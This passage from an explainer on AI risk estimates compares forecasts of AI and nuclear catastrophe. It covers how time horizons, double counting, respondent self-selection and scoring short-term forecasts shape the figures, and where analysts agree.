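The time horizon can change a figure just as much. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Ord's figure for AI was 10% over a century. If the risk were constant, Hubinger's figure would mean more than 1% a year and Ord's about 0.1%. The AI Impacts question has no end date, so a respondent who expects a catastrophe in 300 years may give the same answer as one who expects it in five.

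AI and nuclear risk also overlap. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, including 1 percentage point from wars that would not have happened without AI, and a separate 2% chance of some other AI catastrophe. Classifying by weapon gives 5% for nuclear war and 2% for AI, while classifying by cause gives 4% and 3%. An analyst who adds the higher estimate for each risk gets 8% instead of the true total of 7%, because the wars caused by AI are counted twice. The tournament had separate questions about AI and nuclear war, and respondents could reasonably have counted a nuclear war caused by AI under either or both.

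Estimates depend at least as much on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of extinction or severe loss of power was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to self-selection among attendees, although the question's wording and date also differed.

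Interviews with company staff have the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The non-profit that made the series says it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety. They also know more about the subject, so simply discounting their answers would be a mistake too.

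None of these forecasters has a track record on catastrophes. Suppose one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% per century and another puts it at 1%. The first forecast implies about a 95% chance of fifty years without a catastrophe, and the second implies about 99.5%. Fifty such years would therefore favour the second forecast by a factor of only 1.05, which would hardly help anyone choose between them.

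Forecasts about smaller events can be checked, but the results haven't settled the matter. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament in 2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This is a reason to distrust very low estimates of risk that depend on slow progress. But the people who did better on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others.

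### Small increases in large risks

A ranking of separate dangers can be misleading about AI even if every figure in it is correct, because AI may do most of its harm by making an old danger slightly worse. For example, AI might raise the nuclear experts' 5% chance of more than 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 to 6%. It might also create an entirely new danger, such as a drone swarm that kills a million people, with a 0.5% chance over the same period. In that case, AI would be twice as likely to cause a catastrophe through the added nuclear risk as through the swarm. If the nuclear war would kill 100 million people, the added nuclear risk would mean 1 million more deaths on average, compared with 5,000 from the swarm.

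A rise of a fifth from the superforecasters' 1% adds only 0.2 percentage points. The swarm is then the more likely of the two, but the extra nuclear risk still accounts for 40 times as many deaths on average.

By the same arithmetic, an unlikely danger can also rank first if it would kill enough people. A 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people means 8 million deaths on average, more than either of the others. So people who accept even a small chance of extinction tend to put loss of control first, while those who think the chance is far lower, or that no one can estimate it, tend to put nuclear war or pandemics first.

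### Where analysts agree

Almost all analysts who compare human-made and natural dangers rank the human-made ones higher. Ord estimates the gap at more than a thousandfold. The only natural danger that RAND's assessment lists among the growing risks is pandemics, which people can also cause.

Analysts also widely agree that AI can amplify older dangers, whatever it may do by itself. RAND, Stauffer and colleagues, Garcia, and Maas and colleagues all make this point, and they and the forecasters mention nuclear weapons and engineered disease most often. Analysts whose estimates of the risk from superintelligence differ by a factor of a hundred can still agree that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons.

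Wherever forecasters gave figures for both, they rated extinction much less likely than a catastrophe with survivors. When asked to rate dangers by concern or severity, both AI researchers and the World Economic Forum's much broader group placed false information at or near the top.

Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rankings are not fully independent. Ord's book is standard reading in the field, many of the same specialists answer the surveys and write the reports, and the official assessments cite the surveys. Analysts who learned from the same few sources can share a mistake, as banks can when they all use the same model.
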